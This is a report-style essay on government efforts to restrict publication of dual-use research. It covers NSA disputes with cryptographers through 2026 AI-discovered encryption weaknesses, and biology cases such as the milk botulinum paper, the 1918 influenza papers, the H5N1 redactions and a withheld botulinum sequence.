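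Merkle had less say over publication than Davida or Hellman. They had university officials who would speak up for them, whereas Merkle's employer made the decision and had its own reasons to keep the government happy. The NSA persuaded the company not to publish the paper but still failed to suppress it, because a reviewer who had made no promise to withhold it could release it alone.

### The agency's reputation

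In the 1990s the dispute moved from research papers to the products people used. Castro (2026) recalls in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that in 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device for which government agencies would hold spare keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious weakness in it, and the administration eventually dropped the plan. The government also tried and failed to control the export of strong encryption software.

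Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 did more lasting damage by revealing that the NSA had secretly tried to undermine encryption, partly by influencing a standard for generating keys. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that had issued the standard, later withdrew it. Any author who sends a paper to the NSA has to trust the agency to use it to protect people, and after 2013 a cautious cryptographer had good reason to doubt that it would.

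### What Anthropic published in 2026

For most of this history, the agency worried about papers that made codes stronger. By 2026 it worried more about results that weakened codes, and AI systems were producing some of these.

On July 28, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found improved attacks on two encryption methods. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither result threatened any system in use. The more serious result was an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that NIST was considering as a standard. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The model found the attack, which halved the effective strength of HAWK's keys, in about 60 hours at a cost of roughly $100,000. The other result was a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its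 kind, and was too slow to be practical.

Anthropic disclosed the attack to HAWK's designers in June and notified NIST's public mailing list when it published in July. In coordinated disclosure, the people who can fix a flaw usually hear about it first. The company also gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. The decision to publish was fairly easy, since NIST runs its competitions so that people will find such flaws before anyone depends on the method.

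The announcement ended with the harder question of what researchers should do if a model finds a weakness that attackers could use at once. Anthropic thought the answer would need input from universities, government and industry, but developments outpaced that discussion.

On November 30 the company published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several new encryption standards. NIST designed these "post-quantum" standards for when quantum computers can break today's public-key systems. Three of the papers supported the security of some lattice systems, and the fourth described a new attack that would need a quantum computer. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers, found that the attack did not break the two main US lattice standards. But the panel expected the attack to improve and advised organizations to keep switching to post-quantum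 encryption.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography, reached a similar view. She wrote that the attack would need "astronomical" computing resources to threaten any system in use, and that it did not speed up attacks by ordinary computers on the main lattice systems (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). Because Anthropic had published the papers, she and the panel could check the mathematics and reassure people within days.

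### What Anthropic and OpenAI kept back

Nobody outside a small circle could do the same for a second group of results. On December 2, the US government announced in two notices that American AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The notices seemed to disagree. The NSA, writing alone, called the discoveries "a significant threat," according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). In a joint notice with the federal cybersecurity agency and the White House cyber office, the NSA said it saw no "immediate and widespread threat." Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two.

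They may not strictly contradict each other, since a weakness can be serious in the long run without helping any attacker right away. But readers had no details to judge by. Cryptocurrencies, which depend on encryption, fell sharply in the following days. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that even security experts struggled to tell how bad the problem was.

Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic tried to calm things down with a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so the remedy is to switch to different encryption, not to patch software. The companies said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers and pose no immediate threat to the public. They had promptly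 reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when."

The statement does not name any affected algorithm. The companies are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, because the dates could help a rival estimate how capable a model has to be to make the same discoveries.

Even this careful statement reveals that the weaknesses exist, that AI can find them and that they lie outside the new standards. In Bostrom's terms, the companies have withheld the data hazard but released part of the idea hazard. They could hardly avoid this, because few organizations will pay to replace their encryption early unless someone tells them that what they have is vulnerable.

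The secrecy harms defenders less than it would in biology. A laboratory that wants to make a vaccine has to study the dangerous virus, but a bank can switch to post-quantum encryption, which already exists, without knowing how the old system fails. The bank might still want to know which of its systems to replace first. Bitcoin owners have a similar problem, because they cannot tell from the statement whether the mathematics that protects their coins is affected.

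### Did the NSA ask the companies to stop?

Several news organizations reported that the agency wanted more than a say in what the companies published. On December 3 the New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. According to the summary in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency also asked them to confine any further work to a small team in close contact with it. It had made the request weeks earlier, before rumors spread online that Anthropic had broken a major cipher.

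VandeHei (2026), in the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, traced the private talks back to the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei wrote that the administration asked them to pause and that it was unclear whether all of them did.

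In a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), two anonymous sources said that all three companies had paused their research. Google's had more or less stopped in November, and one of the sources said Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

They also described rules that the NSA was considering and had shared with the companies. Under these rules, people in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography. The agency would see significant findings first, and the companies would limit what paying customers could discover about weaknesses in encryption. Reuters could not find out whether the government meant to make the rules mandatory, or which agency would enforce them.

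The joint statement of December 5 does not mention a pause. It defends testing models for their ability to break codes, arguing that defenders gain time when someone finds a weakness early. On December 8, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

The agency's denial conflicts with three news reports. All three rely at least partly on unnamed sources, some of whom may be the same people. Still, the reports agree on the main point, and OpenAI did not contradict it when Reuters asked for comment, instead pointing to the joint statement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work should proceed.

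At least some of the research probably stopped after conversations with the government, but it is much less clear how firmly anyone asked for that. An official may describe a conversation as advice while the company treats it as an instruction, especially if nothing is in writing. Something similar happened in 1977, when the NSA disowned Meyer's letter, but two universities had already called their lawyers. A Senate committee investigated that case.

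Anthropic's lattice papers are also hard to reconcile with a complete halt, because they appeared on November 30, about two months after its work had supposedly gone on hold. The researchers may have finished the work before the pause, or the pause may have applied only to codes in use today, which would make it narrower than the headlines suggested.

### Slower disclosure or slower research

Goldwasser would welcome closer coordination between the AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers. She accepts that researchers should be careful about revealing a weakness in a system people depend on, particularly when others need time to assess and repair it, but she objects to slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a code because many people have tried and failed to break it, so a code that nobody is allowed to attack with the best tools gives no such assurance. And no one can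 assume that a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser cofounded a company that sells encryption products and might gain from a rush to improve security, but her argument does not depend on that.

Christopher Soghoian, a security expert quoted by Reuters, made the same point: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." He expected foreign AI companies to do whatever research Americans could not. Castro, who writes for a technology policy think tank in Washington, argues that limits on finding weaknesses would leave American consumers, companies and the government more exposed.

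The case for restriction starts with the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. AI companies are responsible for their own security, so a secret result is only as safe as the computers that store it. Careful disclosure doesn't reduce this risk. Theft is therefore the best argument for pausing the research as well as the publication, since a rival can't steal a result that nobody has found.

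Officials can also point to how long it takes to replace encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI are rushing to finish switching their systems in the first half of 2027, after planning to take several years. Both have plenty of money and skilled engineers, and know exactly what they are worried about. Hospitals, local governments and makers of equipment that stays in use for decades will probably take much longer. A full description of the weaknesses now could give attackers years to use them. It is already too late to protect some messages, because adversaries are collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, according to the NSA.

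But a long replacement period is a reason for secrecy only if the secret can last. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are about 90 days behind American ones. If that gap applied to code-breaking, a Chinese laboratory that chose to look for the same weaknesses could find them by early March 2027. The two companies might not finish switching until the end of June, almost four months later, and most other organizations would still be vulnerable then. The estimate could easily be wrong, because it compares general ability and these weaknesses were found using models that the companies have not released.

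By the same estimate, a pause has a serious downside. According to one source, Anthropic has already lost nearly two months of a 90-day lead. Meanwhile, people are moving to newer codes that have had less scrutiny than the old ones. Anthropic's work on HAWK is the kind of research that would reveal a flaw in a replacement before people come to rely on it.

These arguments support treating different work differently. Withholding the details of a confirmed weakness in a widely used system has a clear benefit and, because the replacement exists, does only modest harm to defenders. A general halt to research would harm them much more, in part by stopping tests of the replacement. An intermediate option would be to let a small, well-guarded team continue, which is close to what the New York Times reported that the NSA wanted. Fewer people could then leak a result, but an agency that breaks codes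 would help choose who tests the world's encryption.

The agency has an obvious conflict of interest, since an early look at every new weakness would help it read other people's messages. But in December it urged organizations to abandon the affected encryption at once, which is some evidence that exploiting the weaknesses was not its main aim. It may still have exploited them where it could while protecting American systems.

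### When the authors are companies

In 1981 the NSA had to deal with scattered academics, any of whom could refuse to take part, whereas in 2026 it needed to reach only three companies. An agreement is much easier to keep when fewer parties could decide to publish alone. By VandeHei's account, the talks remained secret for months. When people talked to reporters, they revealed the alleged pause but apparently nothing about the mathematics.

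The companies also have more to lose by refusing. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime." If he is right, a company that refused a request about cryptography would displease an agency that influences whether it can sell its next product. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, praised cooperation between the companies and the government as essential to "America's commercial leadership." Executives would have understood that their commercial interests were under discussion, even if Clayton did not mean the remark as a threat.

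Altman's support for the government does not settle whether the restrictions are wise. He may sincerely believe that officials should make these decisions, and elected governments have a better claim to make them than a company does. But an executive in his position would have good reason to say so even if he did not believe it. Similarly, Xerox agreed to the agency's request in 1989 without having to be convinced that Merkle's paper was dangerous.

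Legal protections matter less when a company has voluntarily agreed to stay silent. The First Amendment limits what the government can order, and the Justice Department's 1978 opinion applied it to cryptographers, but neither helps an employee of that company. Davida could complain to his chancellor and the newspapers, but a researcher at an AI company who did the same would risk their job and might reveal what everyone was trying to protect.

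Under the 1981 scheme, authors could appeal to a committee, and people outside the NSA chose most of its members. Reuters mentions nothing comparable among the new proposals. One source told Reuters that foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if it were classified. AI companies employ experts from all over the world and would have to seek exemptions for the foreign ones or give the work to Americans.

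The proposed limits on customers would go further still. The old scheme covered finished papers, which authors could always decline to submit. If a company trains its models to refuse questions about breaking codes, the refusal also affects a professor who has not agreed to any limits and may never learn that the government had an interest. Anthropic and OpenAI are already adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used encryption. A filter that blocks a criminal may also block someone checking whether a hospital's encryption is safe, since both would ask the model to find the same weakness.

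## What happened when authors of biology papers were asked to remove details?

American health officials had much less leverage over biologists than the NSA had over AI companies. When they objected to papers in 2005 and 2011, they could only make requests, and the journals eventually published the science that worried the officials. In the four cases below, only two papers, both from 2013 and about a new botulinum toxin, appeared without key data. Their authors had proposed leaving the data out, and other laboratories later contradicted the reason for doing so.

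### The milk paper

In 2005 Lawrence Wein, a professor of management science at Stanford, and his graduate student Yifan Liu modeled a terrorist attack on the US milk supply with botulinum toxin, a powerful nerve poison. *Bioterror paper gets online* (Check, 2005) reported their estimate that one attack could expose about 568,000 people to a potentially lethal dose. Their paper also looked at ways to prevent such an attack. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* accepted it after an extra security check, in line with the editors' 2003 statement.

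The health department had not funded the work and found out about it late. The journal had put an advance copy on a password-protected website for journalists. According to *Feds*, a news report from the time, people who downloaded the copy called the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for comment, and the FDA told the department. The department then asked the journal to pull the paper. ScienceNow's *HHS Asks PNAS to Pull Bioterrorism Paper* called the request unprecedented. On May 27, three days before the planned publication date, the journal took the paper off its schedule.

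Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the department, gave his reasons in a letter to the National Academy of Sciences, which publishes the journal. BioSpace's *Agency Delays Publishing Scientific Paper* quotes him as calling the paper a "road map for terrorists." He thought it gave too much detail about weak points in how companies process and distribute milk. The academy agreed to look at the paper again, and its representatives met with government officials.

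McCook's *PNAS publishes bioterror paper, after all* reports that the journal published the paper "as originally accepted" four weeks after the delay began. In an editorial defending the decision, Bruce Alberts, the academy's president, wrote that much of the information was already easy to find on the internet, so the paper would give terrorists no new ideas, and that open analysis of threats can make a country safer. He also had a practical reason, quoted in HealthDay's *Bioterrorists Could Poison Milk Supply With Botulism* (2005). The government wanted every dairy company to follow the safety guidelines it had issued, and Alberts expected the public and state governments to help once they knew of the danger. Simonson's spokesman said that he respected the decision but did not agree with it.

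The dairy industry made a stronger case against publication than the government did. Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association, writing in the National Academies' *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply*, argued that information an organized terrorist group might already have could still be new to a disturbed person who copies crimes from the news. He also disputed Wein's claim that the industry had to be pushed into taking security seriously. The FDA had raised the threat with dairy companies in 2002, and they had since adopted measures such as new seals for milk tankers without publicity.

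Detlefsen also objected that the paper was wrong. Wein had relied on experiments with other foods, such as canned corn and tomato soup, to estimate how much toxin would survive pasteurization. Government scientists had tested milk itself in the 1950s and found that pasteurization destroyed 99% of the toxin. More recent tests had similar results. But Detlefsen conceded that neither set of results was public, which weakens his argument for secrecy. Wein could not use these results, so the public got a more frightening estimate than the government's data supported. If officials had shown him the results in confidence before he submitted the paper, he might have corrected it without any dispute over publication.

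Milton Leitenberg, a biosecurity scholar at the University of Maryland, also doubted that terrorists could obtain the toxin as easily as Wein assumed. If he and Detlefsen were right, the paper was less useful to an attacker than Simonson feared, but also a poorer guide for anyone trying to protect the milk supply.

Elisa Harris, another Maryland analyst, thought the episode showed that the 2003 statement was not enough and that journals needed real guidelines. Alberts suggested the paper as a case study for the NSABB. The board was set up to advise on this kind of dispute, but it first met two days after the paper came out.

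### The 1918 virus

The board got its first manuscripts to review that September. They were about the virus that caused the influenza pandemic of 1918 and 1919, which killed an estimated 50 million people. Researchers had worked out the virus's complete genetic sequence and rebuilt it. *Nature* was about to publish a paper on the last of its genes to be sequenced, and *Science* one on the reconstructed virus and its effects in mice.

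According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*, *Science* had already consulted the heads of three federal health bodies, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and all of them thought the benefits far outweighed the risks. Then, at the last minute, the health secretary, Michael Leavitt, insisted that the NSABB review the work. American Scientist's *The Fear of the Known* reports that these late concerns nearly stopped publication.

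The board met in private and voted unanimously for publication. Minutes of a later meeting (NSABB, 2005) show that it asked for additions and no cuts. It wanted the papers to explain the health benefits to the public, and to say more about how the researchers had protected themselves and others from accidental infection and kept the virus from people who should not have it. In the printed *Science* paper, the researchers wrote that they had taken strict precautions to protect themselves, the public and the environment, and that the work was meant to protect public health. *Science* also ran an editorial by Phillip Sharp, a Nobel laureate at MIT, describing the review and the benefits of the research. In November, an NIH official told the board that the health department had adopted all its recommendations, and that the journals had appreciated its input but found the timing inconvenient.

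Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, wrote more bluntly that he would "have published the paper even if the NSABB had voted otherwise" (quoted in Evans, Selgelid and Simpson, 2022, *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*). The 1985 presidential directive on fundamental research allowed him to do so. It is less certain that he would have, because ignoring a unanimous warning about a virus that killed 50 million people would have been much harder than saying afterward that he could have. When the board did object to a paper six years later, *Science* waited for months before publishing it.

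*Unmasking the 1918 Influenza Virus* (Fauci and Gerberding, 2005), by the directors of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases and the CDC, made the official case for openness. It pointed out that the H5N1 bird flu then circulating in Asia had already acquired five of ten genetic changes associated with human-to-human spread of the 1918 virus. Scientists who knew about those changes could watch for the rest. It also said that the techniques were not new and that anyone "with the will and means" could already use them.

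The last argument is weaker than it sounds. If the techniques were widely available, the sequence was the main thing an attacker still lacked, and the papers supplied it. The argument about bird flu is better because it includes a way for health officials to use the information.

The board's most lasting effect was on access to the virus itself. It recommended a federal system to control access to the 1918 strain, and the government added the strain to its list of restricted pathogens and toxins. The law now limited which American laboratories could hold the virus, although anyone could read its sequence.

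### The request to the bird flu researchers

The H5N1 bird flu virus had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another, and nobody knew whether it could ever do so easily. In 2011 two teams with NIH funding showed that modified versions of the virus could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study human influenza. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his paper to *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who had used a different method, sent his to *Nature*.

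Fouchier had described his result at a conference in Malta in September, before the board saw either paper. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him as calling it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make," and the press accepted his description. Any restriction would therefore come too late to hide that such a virus was possible, but it could still withhold the methods and the list of mutations.

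The government asked the NSABB to review both manuscripts that autumn. According to Bionity's *U.S. National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommends Science to publish*, which reproduces a statement from *Science*, the board told the journal on November 30 that it should delete details of the methods and the specific mutations. A written version followed a day later. On December 20 NIH announced that the health department agreed and had passed the non-binding recommendations to both sets of authors and both journals. The board wanted the general conclusions published, with more about the health benefits and the safety precautions.

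In January, 22 members of the board explained the recommendation in *Science*. *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, 2013) includes their article in its collection of official statements. The members called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences and said the board had been unanimous. They accepted that the world needed to know H5N1 could adapt to mammals, so that governments could prepare. But they thought a person, organization or government could use the full papers to make a similar virus, and that the world was not ready for the pandemic that might follow.

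The best argument for their position is the number of people a pandemic could kill. The 1918 virus killed about 2.5% of the people it infected. Evans and colleagues estimate that a pandemic of H5N1 as deadly as the natural strain could kill between 20 million and 1.6 billion people, though they add that the modified viruses were less deadly than this, at least in ferrets. Publishing the methods could not be undone, and if it added only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic that killed 20 million people, the expected toll would still be 2,000 deaths.

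But the same arithmetic can support publication. If the list of mutations gave health officials a one in 10,000 chance of stopping a natural pandemic of the same size, the expected number of lives saved would equal the expected number lost by publishing the methods. So the two sides mostly disagreed about which of two very small probabilities was larger, and neither side could measure either one.

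Kawaoka argued that the work was urgently needed to prevent pandemics. Foreign Policy Blogs (2012) reports that he objected to the redaction and also answered critics, including the editorial board of the *New York Times*, who thought nobody should have done the experiments. Fouchier's results gave supporters of full publication good evidence. The Congressional Research Service explains that each of the five mutations he had identified already existed in some natural H5N1 virus, though no known virus had all five. Someone who knew the list could look for strains that were close to having all of them.

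Other experts doubted that anyone was testing enough birds, or testing fast enough, for a list to help. They also worried that officials who concentrated on five known mutations would miss others with the same effect. Kawaoka himself thought it more important to look for the traits that mutations produce than for particular mutations. His advice is sensible, but it slightly weakens the case for printing the exact list.

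### Who would get the missing details?

According to the NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), the editors of both journals agreed to consider leaving out the data, but only if there was a way to give it to the flu researchers and health officials who needed it. The government said it would set one up.

American policy made restricted release difficult. The 1985 directive left classification as the only alternative to open publication, and *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* points out that classifying the papers was impractical because the teams had done the work in ordinary unclassified laboratories. The remaining option was export controls, under which a scheme to send the details to foreign health laboratories might have needed government permission for each one.

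Restricting access to the results could also disrupt the international sharing of virus samples. Countries where H5N1 circulated had complained for years that they sent samples abroad and got little in return. In May 2011, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed on a framework under which countries share samples and the recipients share the benefits. Fouchier and Kawaoka had received their samples from WHO's network before that, but on December 30 WHO warned that the new research must not undermine the agreement. If the United States decided who could read the results, countries that had supplied samples might stop sending them, and everyone would know less about how the virus was changing.

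On January 20, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in experiments that made H5N1 more transmissible. They later extended the pause, which lasted until January 2013. Meanwhile, the journals held both papers.

WHO invited 22 people to Geneva on February 16 and 17, including scientists involved in the work and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security, then tried to work out how a restricted system would operate. Somebody would have to decide who qualified to receive the details, choose an organization to run the system, send the details safely to laboratories all over the world, and make sure no recipient passed them on.

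The group concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers. Its members thought that a system for restricted release could not be ready in time, and could not keep the details confidential once so many places had received them. They added that a knowledgeable scientist could fill in much of what was missing, because the methods were already widely used. They preferred full publication, but only after a campaign to explain the research to the public and a review of the safety questions. They thought a restricted system might be worth having for some future paper.

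If it was true that scientists could fill in the gaps, redaction would have stopped only less skilled readers, although those may be the majority of potential attackers. But it would also have done little harm to skilled flu laboratories, which could have worked out the missing details. The group's practical objections were more convincing, because there was nowhere to send the details of the mutations, even if they should have stayed secret.

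### The board changes its mind

After the Geneva meeting, the health department said it still supported the December recommendations. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that by then the board was under pressure to overturn them. The Scientist's *Bird Flu Research Reconsidered* reports that on February 29 Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded the research, announced that the government would ask the board to reconsider. NIH asked both authors to submit revised manuscripts that included the information that had emerged in Geneva.

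The board met on March 29 and 30 and received new information. One of the authors clarified that his virus did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air. Like the natural virus, it killed them only when researchers put it directly into the nose or windpipe. The board also saw unpublished data on how H5N1 was evolving in the wild and received a classified briefing on security. The government had just adopted its first policy on DURC, which was meant to catch such projects earlier. When the members asked about the restricted system, officials said they were still looking for one.

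All members now supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. The majority decided that the revised papers would not directly enable misuse and could help with surveillance. They also worried that other countries would accuse the United States of withholding health information. But they said Fouchier should not add anything that would help someone make a virus both highly deadly and able to spread through the air between mammals.

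The six members in the minority thought that his paper already came too close to this. They considered his data "immediately and directly enabling," and Kawaoka's less so because Kawaoka had used a milder virus. They also doubted that the benefits would arrive soon. Mutations selected in a laboratory might not be those that appear in nature, so a published list could lead surveillance teams to look for the wrong ones. The existing surveillance system was also too slow to detect a contagious strain before it had spread.

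The Congressional Research Service notes that the board never stated how much weight it gave to each of its reasons. This makes it hard to tell whether the members had become less worried about the papers or had given up on redaction. Neither paper had a system for restricted release, so the lack of one doesn't by itself explain why the members voted differently on the two. They were evidently still judging the content. But without such a system, a member who would have preferred a redacted version of Fouchier's paper had to choose between printing everything and printing nothing useful, which could have changed a few votes.

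One of the dissenters, Michael Osterholm of the University of Minnesota, complained in a letter to NIH that officials had planned the meeting's agenda "to produce the outcome that occurred," as MDedge's *Controversy over H5N1 flu continues* reports. The experts who addressed the board ran laboratories that did the same kind of research, so its decision would affect their work. He had the same complaint about the Geneva meeting, though he did not accuse anyone of a sinister motive. NIH wrote back to dispute his account. Few people outside such laboratories understand the virus well enough to advise on it, so NIH could hardly have left those experts out, but it could have balanced them with specialists in security or public health who had nothing to gain.

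On April 20 Francis Collins, the director of NIH, announced that he and the health secretary accepted the board's new advice. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, almost seven months after the board first asked for cuts. *Nature* had commissioned its own assessment of the risks and benefits, which also favored full publication. Its editors then announced that in future they would not consider redacting key details from a paper or limiting them to selected readers.

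The board still thought some papers would need restriction. Its report that November listed four features to look for in H5N1 research:

- The work produces a strain that is more contagious, more deadly or otherwise able to do substantial harm to people or animals.
- The harm could happen soon.
- Vaccines, drugs or other defenses are missing or inadequate.
- Misuse would take little further information and only skills and materials that are easy to come by.

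A paper would not need all four features, and one very serious feature might be enough. The members had agreed that defenses against H5N1 were poor, but in March they had split, mainly over the last feature. The list would not have settled their argument, because it doesn't define how much further information counts as "little." The board admitted that these assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments."

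### The Dutch export license

Fouchier also needed an export license from the Dutch government to send the revised paper to *Science* in the United States. Collins had noted in April that Fouchier's work was subject to Dutch law and that the Netherlands was conducting its own review. Dutch officials treated the manuscript as controlled technical information, because European rules against the spread of biological weapons cover know-how as well as viruses.

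Fouchier objected that the rules exempt basic scientific research. He applied under protest, and the Dutch government granted the license at the end of April 2012. His medical center then went to court to establish that he had never needed one. A district court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether the exemption applied.

The government had a reasonable point, because the controls would not cover much of what a weapons program might want to know if any scientist could avoid them by calling a project basic research. Fouchier's supporters could answer that requiring a license to publish is a form of censorship, and that an official who can grant a license can also refuse it. The Dutch government used its licensing power only to review and approve the paper, but this was the only power in any of the four cases that could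 have legally prevented an author from submitting his findings to a journal.

### The botulinum sequence

The researchers at California's health department who found a new type of botulinum toxin in 2013 volunteered to withhold its gene sequence. One of their two papers reported that the gene differed substantially from those of the seven known types, and the other that the antitoxins for those types did not work against the new toxin. Authors normally put such sequences in a public database, but according to Lewis and colleagues, the researchers asked for permission to publish both papers without doing so. The journal agreed "because no antitoxins as yet have been developed," and printed an explanation with the papers.

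The authors had good reasons to withhold the sequence. If their tests were right, an attacker who had it could make a toxin that doctors could not treat. Readers could learn that the toxin existed without seeing the sequence, and the authors could release it once there was a treatment.

Other laboratories then received samples of the bacterium and tested them. They found that the sequence was less unusual than the California team had thought and that, contrary to the first assessment, existing antitoxins worked.

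Other laboratories usually find ordinary scientific mistakes like this one by repeating the work, but the restriction made that harder. The authors had withheld the sequence because, they said, no treatment existed, and few outsiders could check that claim until they had the sequence or the bacterium. The restriction would have done harm even if the authors had been right, because the same laboratories would have been needed to develop a new antitoxin. Nobody seems to have measured how much time was lost.

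Lewis and colleagues also think the danger was limited from the start. State weapons programs had struggled to spread even very lethal toxins over large areas, and a terrorist would need considerable skill to turn a gene sequence into a weapon. They see the worst case as a new means of terror, far short of a global catastrophe, and lean toward at least limited disclosure.

Paul Keim, a microbiologist who had chaired the NSABB during the bird flu dispute, wrote in a commentary on the new results that scientists have a duty to reduce the risks of dangerous research, but also a duty to let others work on defenses. He added that it is unethical to "impede research competitors for personal, professional, or commercial motives." Whatever their motives, authors who control access to a result have a head start on the rest of the field while the restriction lasts, so they are not the best people to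 decide alone who gets the data or when the restriction should end.

### Timing, proposer and access

| Papers | Who proposed the change | When | Was there a way to share the details? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk supply, 2005 | Health department | Days before the planned publication date | No | Printed unchanged after four weeks |
| 1918 influenza, 2005 | NSABB, after the health secretary asked for a review | Shortly before publication | None needed, as the board asked for additions | Printed in full |
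| H5N1, 2011–2012 | NSABB, through the health department | After a conference talk, while journals were considering the papers | The journals required one, but nobody built it | Printed with methods and mutations after about five and seven months |
| Botulinum toxin, 2013 | Authors | Before publication | Some laboratories received the bacterium | Printed without the sequence |

All three government interventions came late. David Relman of the NSABB complained that the board had taken up the bird flu papers "at the eleventh hour and fifty-ninth minute." But the government had more time with those papers than with the others, and it still didn't get the redactions it wanted. An earlier start would have helped only if somebody had used the time to build the system for restricted release. Discussion before the Malta conference might also have kept Fouchier's result out of the news until there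 was a plan for handling it.

Who made the proposal mattered a great deal. The California researchers held the sequence and could keep it out of every version of their papers without anyone else's consent. The health department needed the agreement of two research teams and two journals, and in practice the support of WHO and the countries that supplied virus samples. One voluntary redaction is not enough to show that authors' own proposals usually succeed, especially since a gene sequence is easier to remove from a paper than a method is. It does show that a journal will print a paper without an important piece if the authors want to leave it out.

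Sharing the details with other experts also lets them find out whether the danger is real. The tests on the botulinum bacterium showed that existing antitoxins worked. Wein never got to see the government's results on pasteurized milk. In the bird flu dispute, a small group at the Geneva meeting had the full papers for two days, and the clarifications that followed made the virus look less deadly than Fouchier's remarks in Malta had suggested.

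When a closer look shows that a result is more dangerous than expected, the people who know have good reason to say nothing, so such cases are less likely to become public. The public cases therefore don't establish that first assessments are usually too alarming.

The US government never built the system the journals had asked for. According to Evans and colleagues, the NSABB reported in 2016 that attempts to restrict unclassified research to the people who needed it had been "to date unsuccessful." *Science* accepted tiered access for a paper on AI protein design in 2025, but by then a private organization had offered to run it.

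## What makes authors agree or refuse?

No controlled study appears to have tested what persuades scientists to withhold a result. Researchers would need to send different requests to similar authors and compare how many agreed. But few authors have a dangerous paper at any one time, and an experimenter could hardly invent a danger to test their reactions. The evidence is therefore indirect, and much of it concerns people who held back without being asked or who received a different kind of request.

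### Scientists who held back unasked

In 2007 the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) emailed a survey to 10,000 AAAS members in the life sciences. According to the National Academies' *Results of the Survey* (2009), 1,570 people (15.7%) completed it. Of the 1,744 who answered a question about whether they had changed their work because someone might misuse it for bioterrorism, 260 (15%) had made at least one change. The most common was to say less about their research in conversation (156 people). Only 38 had modified a manuscript, and 24 had decided against submitting one. The survey did not offer delay as an answer, so it can't show how many had waited.

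People who worried about misuse were probably more likely to respond. A quarter of the respondents said they had worked with pathogens or toxins on the government's restricted list, but the committee that analyzed the answers estimated that fewer than a tenth of American life scientists could legally be doing so. Some may have been counting work they did before the rules, or been unsure what was on the list. But even if none of the scientists who didn't answer had changed anything, 260 of the 10,000, or 2.6%, had. That is far more than specialists expected. At a biosecurity meeting in March 2008, 43 of 59 attendees guessed that fewer than ten American life scientists had taken such steps.

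Journal authors rarely have to decide whether to change a paper over dual-use concerns. The National Academies cite figures from the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), whose journals had screened more than 16,000 manuscripts. Authors had modified four of them, and two others went unpublished because their authors would not supply full details of their methods. ASM later said it has never refused a paper over dual-use concerns, which is consistent with these figures because those two papers were held back for being incomplete. Authors who want to withhold details may therefore need an editor's consent.

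*Hey, You've Got to Hide Your Work Away* (Malakoff, 2013) describes a method that the genome scientist Harold Garner and his team kept out of journals. After the anthrax letters of 2001, they had the idea that laboratories could put a hidden genetic "barcode" in their strains to help investigators trace a stolen or escaped pathogen. Garner worried that publishing the method would also help someone evade detection, so the team described it in a paper for a few government agencies and did not circulate it widely.

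David Franz, a former commander of the US Army's infectious disease laboratory, told Malakoff that scientists there had accidentally made a virus strain in the 1990s that resisted a potential treatment. After discussing it, they put the whole experiment in the autoclave, a machine that sterilizes with steam. Franz did not hear anyone say that it could make a paper in *Science* or *Nature*.

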